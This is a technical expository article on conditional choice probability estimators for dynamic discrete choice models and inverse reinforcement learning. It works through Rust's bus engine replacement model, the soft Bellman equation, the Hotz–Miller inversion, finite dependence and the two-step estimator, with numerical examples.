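# Conditional choice probability methods as cheap alternatives to full inverse planning

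## What is being inferred, and why is full inverse planning costly?

Conditional choice probability methods are statistical techniques for inferring what a person wants from a record of their choices over time. The economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller introduced them in 1993. They apply where a choice today changes the situation the person will face later, as when a worker weighs a job offer or a manager keeps an old machine running for another month. A single choice does not reveal the reason for it. The manager may think repairs are cheap, or may think they are expensive but a new machine is even more so, and an analyst has to model the manager's planning to tell which.

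The direct way to infer a reward from behaviour is full inverse planning. The analyst guesses a reward, computes how someone with that reward would behave, compares the result with the recorded behaviour, then revises the guess and repeats. Computing the behaviour takes most of the work, because it means solving a planning problem for every guess. Hotz and Miller proposed avoiding most of this work by estimating long-run values from how often people choose each action.

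Economists study this problem with dynamic discrete choice models, in which a forward-looking person picks among finitely many actions. Machine-learning researchers call it inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward and looks for good behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find that they use similar mathematics for different purposes. Economists mostly want to predict behaviour under rules that nobody has tried. For example, Denmark has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past sales are little help in predicting the effect of a lower tax, but economists can forecast it with a model of what car owners want. Engineers want a reward they can use to train a machine. A Google Maps project fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips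 and used it to recommend routes. A table of who did what, and how often, would serve neither purpose well, because it describes behaviour only in the circumstances that produced it.

### The bus workshop

The standard example is a small one. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin. Every month, for every bus, Zurcher either kept the engine going with normal maintenance or put in a rebuilt one. Rust obtained ten years of odometer readings and workshop records, and estimated the model on 104 buses. It has these parts:

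- The state s is what the analyst can see of the situation, here the mileage since the last replacement. Rust cut it into 90 bins of 5,000 miles.
- The action a is to keep or to replace.
- The transition probability p(s′|s,a) is the chance that next month's state is s′. A bus with its old engine stayed in the same bin in about 35 per cent of months, moved up one bin in 64 per cent and moved up two in the rest. Replacement sets the mileage back to zero.
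- The reward r(s,a) is the month's payoff, here a cost with a minus sign. In the simplest version keeping costs θ₁s, which rises with mileage, and replacing costs a flat θ₂.
- The discount factor β, between 0 and 1, is the weight of a payoff next month relative to the same payoff now.
- The policy π(a|s) is the probability that Zurcher takes action a in state s. Economists call it the conditional choice probability.

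The analyst wants to infer θ, the pair of costs, parts of which are not recorded in any accounts. When an engine fails on the road, the bus company pays for a tow and a repair, and it also loses some goodwill among the passengers. θ₁ includes Zurcher's own idea of what that goodwill is worth. Rust had no records of breakdowns, so he could estimate only the total.

The costs that justify replacing an engine do not balance within a single month, because a new engine saves money for years. Rust fitted the model to the newer buses once with β = 0.9999 and once with β = 0, which describes a manager who looks no further than the current month. With β = 0, explaining the same replacements requires an operating cost that rises about 23 times as steeply with mileage. Yet the two versions fit the record almost equally well: Rust's test rejected β = 0 at a significance level of 0.029 for the newer buses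 and 0.053 for a group of older ones. The inferred reward therefore depends heavily on how far ahead Zurcher is assumed to plan, and his choices provide only weak evidence about that assumption.

### Taste shocks

If mileage were all that mattered, an optimal manager would keep every engine below a threshold mileage and replace every engine above it. Zurcher replaced engines at mileages from 82,400 to 387,300, and no value of θ can reconcile a threshold with that spread. Under the model, a single replacement on the wrong side of the threshold has probability zero, so the whole record has probability zero too.

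Rust attributed the apparent randomness in Zurcher's choices to factors the analyst doesn't observe. Each month every action has a taste shock ε(a), an addition to its payoff that Zurcher knows before he chooses. A bad shock to keeping might be a failed component, and a good one a driver's report that the bus is running smoothly. A bad shock to replacing might mean that every service bay is full. Zurcher's choice is exactly optimal given these shocks, and it looks random only because the analyst doesn't see them. An analyst could instead add a random error to the predicted action, but Rust objected that this contradicts the model, since it supposes a manager who works out the best plan and then departs from it for no reason.

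Two assumptions keep the shocks manageable. The first, conditional independence, is that each month's shocks are independent of earlier ones given the mileage, and have no effect on next month's mileage. Rust admitted that this is a strong assumption. If Zurcher leaves a cracked part in place in March, for example, it must not make April's shock any worse. The second assumption is that the shocks are independent across actions and follow a type 1 extreme value, or Gumbel, distribution, in which the chance that a shock falls below x is exp(−exp(−(x − m))), where m sets the location. Rawat and Rust acknowledge that convenience motivates both assumptions. With normally distributed shocks, the formulas below would have no closed form.

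### The softmax rule and the soft Bellman equation

Let V(s) be the expected value of being in state s before the month's shocks are visible. Let Q(s,a), the choice-specific value, be the expected discounted reward from taking a in s and choosing well afterwards, leaving out the current shock. Then

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) V(s′).

Once Zurcher sees the shocks, he takes the action with the largest Q(s,a) + ε(a), so V(s) is the average of that maximum. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, works it out in a few lines. The largest of several independent quantities falls below x only if all of them do, so its distribution function is a product:

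Π_a exp(−exp(−(x − Q(s,a) − m))) = exp(−exp(−(x − m)) · Σ_a exp Q(s,a)).

This is again a Gumbel distribution, with location m + log Σ_a exp Q(s,a). The mean of a Gumbel variable lies about 0.577 above its location. Setting m = −0.577 therefore gives the shocks a mean of zero, and what remains is

V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a).

A similar integral, over all the levels at which one action can beat the others, yields the choice probabilities:

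π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ_a′ exp Q(s,a′).

This is the softmax rule, which economists call the multinomial logit. Zurcher replaces the engine half the time if keeping and replacing are worth the same, and about 5 per cent of the time if keeping is worth 3 units more. Only differences in Q affect these probabilities, and the unit is set by the size of the shocks, which the analyst fixes by convention. Rust used the workshop's actual replacement costs, about 8,000 dollars an engine, to convert these units into dollars.

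Substituting V into the equation for Q gives the soft Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) log Σ_a′ exp Q(s′,a′).

The ordinary Bellman equation of dynamic programming uses the largest Q(s′,a′) where this one uses the logarithm of a sum. The logarithm is never below the largest value and exceeds it by at most log |A|, where |A| is the number of actions. For keep-or-replace, which has two actions, the maximum difference is log 2, or about 0.69.

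Q appears on both sides of the equation, and the value in each state depends on the values in the states that may follow it, so the analyst has to solve for all of them together. Kang proves that there is exactly one solution and that repeated substitution converges to it. This is because if we substitute any two guesses for Q into the right-hand side, the largest gap between the results is at most β times the largest gap between the guesses.

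### The same equations from entropy

Machine learning researchers derived these equations without taste shocks, using a principle from *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010). To apply it to rewards, the analyst first lists features, the quantities that are added up in the reward, such as the number of replacements. The analyst then looks for a policy whose expected discounted feature totals match those in the record. Many policies do, so the analyst picks the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one least committed to any pattern that the record does not require. The entropy of a policy in state s is −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is zero when one action is certain and greatest when all are equally likely. This constrained maximisation has one multiplier for each feature, and the multipliers are the reward parameters θ.

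The softmax policy is optimal for a person who receives a bonus equal to the policy's entropy. In state s, this person chooses probabilities q_a to maximise Σ_a q_a Q(s,a) − Σ_a q_a log q_a. Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier to make the probabilities sum to one, makes q_a proportional to exp Q(s,a). Substituting these probabilities into the objective gives log Σ_a exp Q(s,a), the same V(s) as before.

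The difference between causal entropy and the entropy of whole histories matters when the outcomes of actions are partly random. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that causal entropy conditions at each step only on what the agent knows by then, so it counts only the randomness of the actions. The entropy of whole histories also counts the randomness of the transitions, so maximising it would favour policies that steer towards unpredictable situations, a risk-seeking bias. A simulation in *Bus engine replacement* (2026), part of the documentation for the econirl software, shows the size of the error in one case. The true costs were 0.01 and 2.0. Maximum causal entropy recovered 0.012 and 2.011, the same figures as Rust's method. The version that uses the entropy of whole histories returned −0.006 and 1.685, which makes engine wear a benefit.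 The simulated manager followed the softmax rule by construction, so the exercise checks the algebra but doesn't test whether the method describes real managers.

Kang states the equivalence as a theorem. If the shocks have mean zero and standard scale, and the entropy bonus has weight one, both models imply the same Q, policy and distribution of records, so no amount of choice data can distinguish between them. Rawat and Rust find it hard to see why anybody should care about entropy for its own sake. The economic model doesn't assume that anyone does, because its entropy term comes from the shocks. A person picks an unattractive action only when its shock is large, and an action's shock averages −log π(a|s) over the months when the person picks it. The average of this quantity over the actions the person picks is the entropy of the policy.

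The interpretation could still matter to whoever uses the result. A successor who attributed Zurcher's choices to taste shocks would want to know whether the service bays were full, but there would be no such facts to find out if Zurcher simply valued variety.

### Full inverse planning, step by step

With the model in place, the direct method is a loop inside a loop.

1. Choose a trial θ, which fixes the reward r_θ.
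2. Solve the soft Bellman equation for Q_θ in every state.
3. Turn Q_θ into choice probabilities π_θ with the softmax rule.
4. Score the trial by its log-likelihood, the sum of log π_θ(a|s) over all the state–action pairs in the record.
5. Change θ so as to raise the score, and go back to step 2 until no change helps.

This procedure is Rust's nested fixed point algorithm. The fixed point in the name is the solution to step 2, a Q that the right-hand side of the equation maps to itself. Rust first estimated the transition probabilities from the odometer readings, which requires no planning, then ran the loop to estimate the costs.

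Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning reaches step 5 by a different route. It compares the feature totals in the record with those that π_θ would produce. If Zurcher replaced more engines than the current θ predicts, the next θ lowers the replacement cost. Each comparison takes a backward pass to solve for Q_θ, then a forward pass to compute how often a manager with that policy would visit each state. Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues showed in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (2021) that when the reward is linear in the features, this difference in totals equals the gradient of Rust's likelihood, so both algorithms maximize the same function.

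Cognitive scientists use the idea to describe how ordinary people infer one another's intentions. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) treats understanding an action as inverting a model in which agents tend to act rationally towards their goals. In a simple world of moving sprites, the model inferred an agent's goal and predicted what the agent would do when the constraints changed. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) named the framework Bayesian inverse planning. The observer starts with a prior probability for each candidate θ, multiplies it by the probability π_θ(a|s) of every observed choice, and rescales the results to sum to one. This gives a probability distribution over possible rewards instead of one best estimate. Each candidate needs its own π_θ, so the observer must still solve a planning problem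 for every possible goal or, if θ is continuous, for every value tried.

The Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning of Ramachandran and Amir (2007), a close relative in machine learning, also uses a softmax but takes its Q from the ordinary Bellman equation. Rawat and Rust point out that this treats variation in behaviour as error. The modelled person makes errors this month but plans as though they will make none later.

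### Counting the cost

The simplest way to carry out step 2 is value iteration, which repeatedly substitutes the current Q into the right-hand side. Each sweep takes about |A||S|² operations, where |S| is the number of states, because every action in every state needs an average over every possible next state. A sweep only multiplies the worst-case error by β, so gaining one decimal digit of accuracy takes about 45 sweeps at β = 0.95 and can take about 23,000 at Rust's β = 0.9999.

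Policy iteration needs far fewer rounds. Each round computes the value of following the current policy forever, by solving |S| linear equations in |S| unknowns, and then uses that value to form a better policy. A few rounds are usually enough even when β is close to 1, but each takes about |S|³ operations.

For the bus these numbers are small. Rust's IBM personal computer needed about 60 seconds to solve for the 90 values. That was only a quarter of the time for each evaluation of the likelihood, most of which went on running through 16,000 monthly observations. The trouble starts when mileage is not enough. Suppose the analyst also wants to track the age of the engine, and then its oil consumption, each in 90 bins:

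| State variables | States | Operations per value-iteration sweep | Operations per policy-iteration step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 16,200 | 729,000 |
| 2 | 8,100 | 131 million | 531 billion |
| 3 | 729,000 | 1.1 trillion | 390 quadrillion |

With N grid points for each of d variables, there are N^d states. Richard Bellman, the founder of dynamic programming, named this growth the curse of dimensionality. The table overstates the work in one respect, because a bus can move up only a bin or two in a month, so nearly all the transition probabilities are zero. Rust estimated that code written for this structure could solve his problem up to four times faster. Such savings delay the difficulty but don't remove it. Chow and Tsitsiklis proved in 1989 that for continuous problems in general, the work any algorithm needs for accuracy ε grows, in the worst case, at least like (1/ε)^(2d_s + d_c),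 where d_s and d_c are the numbers of continuous state and choice variables. Problems with few actions and smooth values may be easier, and random sampling or neural networks can help with them, though Rawat and Rust report that the general usefulness of random sampling is still disputed.

All of this computation is for one θ. The outer search repeats it for every θ it tries, and the number of trials depends on the search method and the number of parameters. A good optimiser can estimate the bus model in about a dozen trials, whereas a method that takes small gradient steps on a θ with many parameters needs a new solution at every step. Some machine-learning methods reduce the computation by solving the inner problem only partially. For example, guided cost learning, which uses a neural network for the reward, improves the policy for only a few iterations before it changes the reward again.

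### Constrained optimisation

Su and Judd (2012), in *Constrained Optimization Approaches to Estimation of Structural Models*, proposed treating the values as unknowns alongside θ. The optimiser maximises the likelihood over both at once, with the Bellman equation as a constraint for each state. The values have to satisfy the equation only at the end, so the optimiser doesn't have to solve it fully at each trial θ. The estimates are the same as those of the nested algorithm, and in simulations of the bus problem Su and Judd found their approach up to three orders of magnitude faster.

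Iskhakov, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on “Constrained Optimization Approaches to Estimation of Structural Models”*, traced most of that gap to the version of Rust's method that Su and Judd had used for comparison. That version solved the inner problem by repeated substitution alone, while Rust's original program switched to Newton's method, which here amounts to policy iteration, once it was near the solution. Rust co-wrote the comment. In the working-paper version (Iskhakov and colleagues, 2015), repeated substitution took nearly 750,000 inner iterations per estimation at β = 0.995, and Rust's combination of the two methods took about 145. With the combination, Rust's method and Su and Judd's each estimated the bus model in less than a tenth of a second.

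Each additional million observations added about one second to the nested algorithm's run time and about seventeen to that of constrained optimisation, because the general-purpose optimiser has to pass through the data many times to compute its derivatives. Iskhakov and colleagues did not claim that this carries over to other models, and they recommended constrained optimisation to people who would rather not write a special solver. But constrained optimisation is still subject to the curse of dimensionality. Every state on the grid adds an unknown and a constraint, and the optimiser's final values must solve the Bellman equation in every state.

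## How can values be read off choice frequencies?

Rust's algorithm and constrained optimisation both have to find the values that go with a reward. Hotz and Miller instead worked backwards from choices to values. If Zurcher behaves as the model assumes, he has already solved his own planning problem, and how often he replaces an engine at each mileage depends on the solution. An analyst who knows these frequencies can recover the values from them without solving the problem again.

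### From probabilities to differences in value

Under the softmax rule this takes one line of algebra. The probability of each action is exp Q(s,a) divided by a sum that is the same for every action in s. The sum cancels when we divide one probability by another, and taking logarithms leaves

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b).

If Zurcher replaces 5 per cent of the engines at some mileage, the value of keeping an engine at that mileage exceeds the value of replacing it by log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94 units. The calculation uses no reward, discount factor or transition probability. It gives the difference between the two values but not their levels.

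Hotz and Miller (1993) proved a more general result as Proposition 1 of *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*. For any known distribution of shocks with a positive, continuous density, at most one set of value differences can produce a given set of choice probabilities. Economists call the step from probabilities to differences the Hotz–Miller inversion.

*On the surjectivity of the mapping between utilities and choice probabilities* (Norets and Takahashi, 2013) gives a short argument that only one set of value differences can produce given choice probabilities. Suppose two different sets gave the same probabilities. Consider the actions whose values rise most from the first set to the second. Any shocks that led the person to one of these actions under the first set still do so under the second, and some shocks that led to other actions now lead to one of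 these. The total probability of these actions must therefore rise, which contradicts the assumption that the probabilities are the same.

Hotz and Miller had not shown that every set of probabilities has matching values, so an analyst's estimated frequencies might have had none, for example when the shocks are normally distributed. Norets and Takahashi proved that matching values exist whenever every action has a positive probability. Sørensen and Fosgerau (2020), in *How McFadden met Rockafellar and learnt to do more with less*, added that the inversion is continuous under Hotz and Miller's assumptions, so a small enough error in the frequencies causes only a small error in the values. An action that never occurs in the record is still a problem for the logit formula, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Sørensen and Fosgerau also derive a version of the inversion that can return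 a set of possible values rather than one, and estimators based on it remain well defined when some frequencies are zero.

Norets and Takahashi's result also means that the frequencies alone can't show which shock distribution is right, since each of these distributions can fit any frequencies with some set of values. For common actions, the choice of distribution matters little. At a replacement rate of 5 per cent, the inferred difference in value is 2.94 with Gumbel shocks and 2.98 with normal shocks of the same variance. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, it is 6.9 with Gumbel shocks and 5.6 with normal ones, so the inferred value of a rare action depends a good deal on the distribution assumed for the unobserved shocks.

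### What −log π measures

The denominator of the softmax rule is exp V(s), so π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

V(s) = Q(s,a) − log π(a|s).

This holds for every action a. The less often an action is chosen, the lower its Q and the larger its correction, and Q plus the correction always equals V(s).

The comparison with entropy used the fact that this correction, −log π(a|s), is the average shock to action a in the months when Zurcher picks it. To prove it, write S for the sum of exp Q(s,b) over all actions b. Zurcher picks a when its total payoff, Q(s,a) + ε(a), is above that of every other action. The probability that he picks a and that this payoff is at most x is an integral over the levels y that it can take:

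∫ exp(Q(s,a) − (y − m)) · exp(−S·exp(−(y − m))) dy = π(a|s) · exp(−S·exp(−(x − m))),

where y runs from −∞ to x. The last factor on the right is the distribution of the largest payoff, the same one that gave V(s) its formula. It doesn't depend on a. So the payoff Zurcher ends up with, shock included, has the same distribution whichever action he picks, and its average is V(s). The average shock to a when he picks it must therefore be V(s) − Q(s,a), which is −log π(a|s).

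If he takes an action 10 per cent of the time, its shock averages 2.30 when he takes it, compared with 0.11 for an action he takes 90 per cent of the time. Hotz and Miller's formula has an extra 0.577 because they set the location of the Gumbel distribution to zero, whereas here the mean is zero.

Arcidiacono and Miller (2019), in *Nonstationary dynamic models with finite dependence*, interpret the same quantity as the value lost by deciding too early. Zurcher can expect Q(s,a) if he commits to action a before seeing the month's shocks, and V(s) if he waits to see them. He loses little by committing to an action he would nearly always choose anyway.

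With other shock distributions, such as the normal, the gap between V(s) and Q(s,a) no longer has this simple formula, and it need not equal the average shock to the chosen action. It is still the value lost by deciding too early, and the analyst can still compute it from choice probabilities. *Supplement to “Conditional Choice Probability Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models”* (Arcidiacono and Miller, 2011) proves that for general shock distributions the gap is a function of the choice probabilities in s alone. The nested logit, in which similar actions have correlated shocks, has a usable formula. If Zurcher could buy rebuilt engines from two suppliers, for example, a month with full service bays would be bad for both options. For an action in such a group, the correction is −σ log π(a|s) − (1 − σ) log π(group|s), where σ is 1 if the shocks are independent and falls towards 0 as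 they become more alike. Normal shocks give no closed form, and Ransom's *Estimating Dynamic Models Without Solving Value Functions* recommends computing the correction by simulation.

### Writing the future in frequencies

Differences in Q combine this month's reward with everything that follows, and the analyst wants to separate the two. Averaging the formula for V(s) over the actions, each weighted by its probability, and writing out Q gives

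V(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) [ r(s,a) − log π(a|s) + β Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) ].

We can substitute the same expression for V(s′) on the right, then for the V(s″) that appears, and so on. V(s) becomes the expected discounted sum of r − log π over all future months, assuming the person keeps choosing with the observed probabilities. The logarithm of a sum in the soft Bellman equation, which represented the person's optimisation, is gone because the observed probabilities already reflect that optimisation. The analyst can estimate π and p from the data, which leaves the reward as the only unknown.

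The sum still runs over the whole future. Hotz, Miller and colleagues (1994), in *A Simulation Estimator for Dynamic Models of Discrete Choice*, approximate it by averaging over simulated future paths. An analyst has to cut each path off somewhere, but at Rust's β of 0.9999, a payoff 46,000 months (nearly four thousand years) ahead still has one per cent of the weight of a payoff today. Some problems have a structure that makes most of this sum unnecessary.

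### Actions that end or reset the problem

The formula V(s) = Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) holds for every action, so the analyst can pick the action whose Q is easiest to work out. The easiest is a terminating action, which leaves the person with no further choices that matter.

Hotz and Miller illustrate this with a couple deciding when to be sterilised. Each year the couple can wait or sterilise. If they wait, a child arrives with probability α. Sterilisation is irreversible, and afterwards the family stays the size it is. Suppose n children are worth r(n) a year. Then the value of sterilising in year t, written W_t(n), is just r(n) added up over the couple's remaining years with discounting. The value of waiting is

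Q_t(n, wait) = r(n) + β { α [W_{t+1}(n+1) − log π_{t+1}(sterilise|n+1)] + (1 − α) [W_{t+1}(n) − log π_{t+1}(sterilise|n)] }.

The inversion lets the analyst use next year's sterilisation rates to calculate what keeping the option of more children is worth, instead of working backwards from the end of the couple's life. If 5 per cent of couples with two children sterilise in a given year, then being free to choose is worth −log 0.05, or 3.0 units, more to such a couple than sterilising that year. This figure accounts for every later year in which they might have another child, because couples consider those years when they decide.

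Hotz and Miller applied their method to white married couples in the 1975 National Fertility Survey. In their model, couples could also use temporary contraception, and the pleasure and expense of a child depended on its age, so the state had to include the date of every birth. Over twenty years, with at most one birth a year, there are about a million possible histories. Because couples could choose sterilisation, Hotz and Miller did not have to solve for all of them. However, the reward they estimated was unconvincing. Statistical tests rejected every specification they tried, and the estimated cost of raising a child was implausibly low.

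Zurcher never reaches an end, but replacing an engine does something almost as useful. It is a renewal action, meaning that the state after it doesn't depend on the state before. Whether a bus had 50,000 or 300,000 miles on its engine, after replacement it has none. Applying the formula to next month's state s′, with replacement as the chosen action, gives

V(s′) = −θ₂ + β V(0) − log π(replace|s′).

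The first two terms are the same for every s′, so they cancel when we compare one mileage with another. What remains in the comparison of this month's two actions is

Q(s,replace) − Q(s,keep) = −θ₂ + θ₁s + β Σ_s′ p(s′|s,keep) [log π(replace|s′) − log π(replace|0)].

The term in brackets is how much more a new engine will be worth next month than one in state s′. This term is positive if Zurcher replaces engines more often at s′ than at zero miles. A kept engine can only stay in its mileage bin or move up one or two, so the sum has three terms. Rust's algorithm had to solve for 90 values together at every trial θ.

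### A machine with two states

The whole calculation can be done by hand for a machine with only two states, new and old. If the owner keeps the machine, it will be old next period, and if the owner replaces it, it will be new. The reward is 0 for keeping a new machine, −θ₁ for keeping an old one and −θ₂ for replacing either. Adding the same amount to all these rewards would change no choice, so one of them can be set to zero. The discount factor is 0.9. Suppose the owner replaces new machines 10 per cent of the time and old ones 40 per cent of the time, and that these frequencies are exact.

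Replacement has the same Q in both states, because it costs the same and leads to the same place. Subtracting V(new) = Q(new,replace) − log 0.10 from V(old) = Q(old,replace) − log 0.40 therefore gives

V(old) − V(new) = log(0.10/0.40) = −1.386.

An old machine is worth 1.386 units less than a new one. For a new machine, the inversion gives

log(0.10/0.90) = Q(new,replace) − Q(new,keep) = −θ₂ + 0.9 [V(new) − V(old)].

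The left side is −2.197 and the last term is 0.9 × 1.386 = 1.248, so θ₂ = 3.445. For an old machine,

log(0.40/0.60) = −θ₂ + θ₁ + 0.9 [V(new) − V(old)],

or −0.405 = −3.445 + θ₁ + 1.248, so θ₁ = 1.792.

To check the answer we can do what full inverse planning does and solve the soft Bellman equation at these costs. Starting from zero in both states, 75 rounds of substitution are enough to get both values within 0.005 of the solution:

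| State | Q(keep) | Q(replace) | V | Replacement probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | −11.53 | −13.73 | −11.42 | 0.10 |
| Old | −13.32 | −13.73 | −12.81 | 0.40 |

The softmax rule returns the original frequencies, and V(old) − V(new) is −1.39, as before.

An analyst who ignored the future would set β to zero and find θ₂ = 2.197, more than a third too low. The owner would seem more willing to pay for a replacement than he is, because the analyst leaves out the benefit of having a new machine next period. The estimate of θ₁ stays at 1.792 because, for this machine, each action has the same future consequences in both states. For Zurcher's buses those consequences depend on the state, and the operating cost was the estimate that changed so much when Rust set β to zero.

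Both analysts reproduce the observed frequencies perfectly, but they disagree about what would happen under new conditions. Suppose a permanent subsidy cuts the cost of replacement by 1 unit. The short-sighted model predicts replacement rates of 23 per cent for new machines and 64 per cent for old ones. Solving the soft Bellman equation with θ₂ = 2.445 gives 19 and 59 per cent. The response is smaller because replacement will also be cheaper next period, which makes it less valuable to have a new machine by then. The old frequencies can't be used for this second calculation because nobody has yet observed choices under the subsidy. Ransom points out that conditional choice probabilities let the analyst avoid solving the planning problem during estimation, but predicting the effects of a lasting change generally still requires solving it.

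### Finite dependence

Many problems have no action that ends or resets them. For example, a person who takes a year off work keeps her experience. The calculation can still stop early if two different first actions can lead to the same later state. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) credits this idea, called finite dependence, to Altuğ and Miller in 1998 and Arcidiacono and Miller in 2011.

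Miller (2023), in *Finite Dependence*, gives an example in which each year of work adds one unit of experience x and a year at home adds none. Working this year and staying home next year leads to x + 1. So does staying home this year and working next year. The value of everything after that is the same on both paths, and it cancels:

Q(x,work) − Q(x,home) = r(x,work) − r(x,home) + β { [r(x+1,home) − log π(home|x+1)] − [r(x,work) − log π(work|x)] },

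where the probabilities in braces are next year's. She doesn't have to follow either path, or even find it attractive. The −log π terms make up the difference between what the path prescribes and what she would do if she were free to choose.

In general, a pair of actions in state s has ρ-period finite dependence if there are two plans, one starting with each action, that lead to the same distribution of states ρ + 1 periods later. Renewal and terminating actions are cases with ρ = 1. Miller also describes a version of the example with ρ = 2, in which working in the first year adds one or two units of experience with equal probability. A woman who stays home in the first year and then works for two years has two units. If she works in the first year and gains one unit, she can reach the same total by working in the second year and staying home in the third. If she gains two units, she can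 do so by staying home in both later years.

The plans can contain actions with negative weights. Suppose an applicant finds a one-period job with probability 0.6 this year and 0.4 next year, and gains experience only if she gets it. To match the effect of applying now, a plan that waits a year would have to apply with weight 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and stay home with weight −0.5. These weights can't be probabilities, but the algebra still works because Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) equals V(s) for every action, so any weighted sum of these expressions also equals V(s) if the weights add up to one.

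Finite dependence also reduces how much the analyst has to assume. Arcidiacono and Miller give the example of schooling decisions in a survey that follows people only into their twenties or thirties. Full inverse planning would require assumptions about when these people retire and what they will want as older workers. With finite dependence, the analyst needs choice probabilities for only a few years after each decision, because the terms for later years cancel.

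Researchers used to look for suitable plans by guesswork, and nearly all applications relied on a terminating or renewal action. For problems with one decision-maker, Arcidiacono and Miller replaced the guesswork with a procedure that uses only the transition probabilities, so an analyst can run it before choosing a form for the reward. In the one-period case, it checks whether a set of linear equations has a solution. Hao and Kasahara (2024), in *Conditional Choice Probability Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, extend this by letting the weights depend on the current state as well as the next one. They argue that two periods are then enough for a large class of models with finitely many states in which actions affect the transitions, including many that economists had thought lacked the property. As part of their evidence, they show numerically that with their weights the remaining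 difference between the two distributions is close to zero. Where it is not exactly zero, the later values don't cancel completely, and dropping them leaves a small error in the inferred difference between the two actions.

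## How does the two-step estimator work, and when is it cheap?

Renewal actions and finite dependence cancel most future terms, so the analyst doesn't have to compute them. Without them, the analyst needs the whole discounted sum of r − log π under the observed choice probabilities, which the two-step estimator computes with linear algebra. The first step, usually called the first stage, estimates the choice and transition probabilities without a model of the reward. The second step holds those estimates fixed and fits the reward parameters.

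### The algorithm

The method needs the least computation when the reward is a weighted sum of K known features, r(s,a) = Σ_k θ_k f_k(s,a). The bus model has two features, one equal to minus the mileage if Zurcher keeps the engine and the other equal to −1 if he replaces it.

1. Estimate π̂(a|s) and p̂(s′|s,a) from the record, by counting if there are few states. Combine them into P̂(s′|s) = Σ_a π̂(a|s) p̂(s′|s,a), the chance of moving from s to s′ under the estimated policy.
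2. For each feature, solve F_k(s) = Σ_a π̂(a|s) f_k(s,a) + β Σ_s′ P̂(s′|s) F_k(s′). The solution F_k(s) is the expected discounted total of the feature from s onwards.
3. Solve the same system once more with h(s) = −Σ_a π̂(a|s) log π̂(a|s) in place of the averaged feature. The solution E(s) is the expected discounted total of the taste shocks that come with the chosen actions.
4. Compute x_k(s,a) = f_k(s,a) + β Σ_s′ p̂(s′|s,a) F_k(s′) and e(s,a) = β Σ_s′ p̂(s′|s,a) E(s′). Then Q(s,a) = Σ_k θ_k x_k(s,a) + e(s,a), and the softmax rule turns Q into choice probabilities. Choose the θ that makes the recorded choices most likely.

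Step 4 is an ordinary logit regression with the x_k as explanatory variables and the coefficient on e fixed at one. Its log-likelihood is concave in θ, so an optimizer can't get stuck at a local maximum below the global one.

The two-state machine from the previous section shows what the explanatory variables look like. Its owner replaces 10 per cent of new machines and 40 per cent of old ones, and β is 0.9. Steps 2 and 3 give these discounted totals:

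| Starting with | Replacements | Periods of keeping an old machine | Taste shocks (E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new machine | 2.913 | 3.827 | 5.470 |
| An old machine | 3.150 | 4.299 | 5.744 |

Replacing leaves the owner with a new machine next period, and keeping leaves an old one. Replacing therefore raises the total number of replacements by 1 + 0.9 × (2.913 − 3.150) = 0.787. The increase is less than one because replacing now makes later replacements less likely. The same subtraction for the other two columns gives the log-odds of replacing, which are −0.787θ₂ + 0.425θ₁ − 0.247 for a new machine and −0.787θ₂ + 1.425θ₁ − 0.247 for an old one. Setting these equal to the observed −2.197 and −0.405 gives θ₁ = 1.792 and θ₂ = 3.445, the costs found before. The fit is exact because there are two costs and two frequencies. With 90 mileage bins, no θ will fit every frequency, so the logit finds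 the θ that fits best overall.

### Counting the savings

Steps 2 and 3 are policy valuation, the calculation that policy iteration repeats until the policy stops changing. Here the analyst does it for only one policy. All K + 1 systems share the same matrix, so a direct solver can factor it once, in about |S|³ operations, and then solve each system in about |S|². The analyst doesn't solve these systems again during the logit search that follows, however many values of θ the search tries.

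In full inverse planning, each trial θ implies a different policy and so a different matrix. For the bus model, a dozen trials with a few rounds of policy iteration each require solving several dozen linear systems with 90 unknowns. The two-step estimator needs one matrix and three right-hand sides. The difference is negligible with only 90 states, but it matters when each solution takes minutes or when the analyst wants to try many sets of features. With the two-step estimator, adding a feature requires solving one more linear system and fitting another logit.

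The size of the system doesn't change, though, so the curse of dimensionality remains. Three state variables with 90 bins each still produce 729,000 equations, and the first stage must also estimate choice probabilities for all those states.

### The fertility application

Hotz and Miller built their estimator for a problem that repetition made difficult. Their survey data came from interviews with couples in 1970 and again at the start of 1976, and included monthly records of contraception. After dropping incomplete records, they had 2,088 couples, who contributed 10,257 couple-years up to and including the year of any sterilisation. In a typical year, 18 per cent of the couples used no contraception, 74 per cent used a temporary method and 8 per cent chose sterilisation.

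Maximum likelihood would have required working backwards through every possible birth history for every trial θ. Two earlier studies, by Kenneth Wolpin and Mark Montgomery, had kept this feasible by assuming that the satisfaction and expense a child brings don't change as the child grows older. Because Hotz and Miller treated sterilisation as a terminating action, they needed only next year's choice probabilities with and without a birth, and didn't have to solve any linear systems.

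Hardly any two couples share a full history, so simple counting didn't work for the first stage. Hotz and Miller instead took a weighted average over all couples, giving the most weight to those closest in age, education and children's ages. This uses older couples in the sample to predict what younger ones will do later, which is reasonable only if behaviour isn't changing from one generation to the next.

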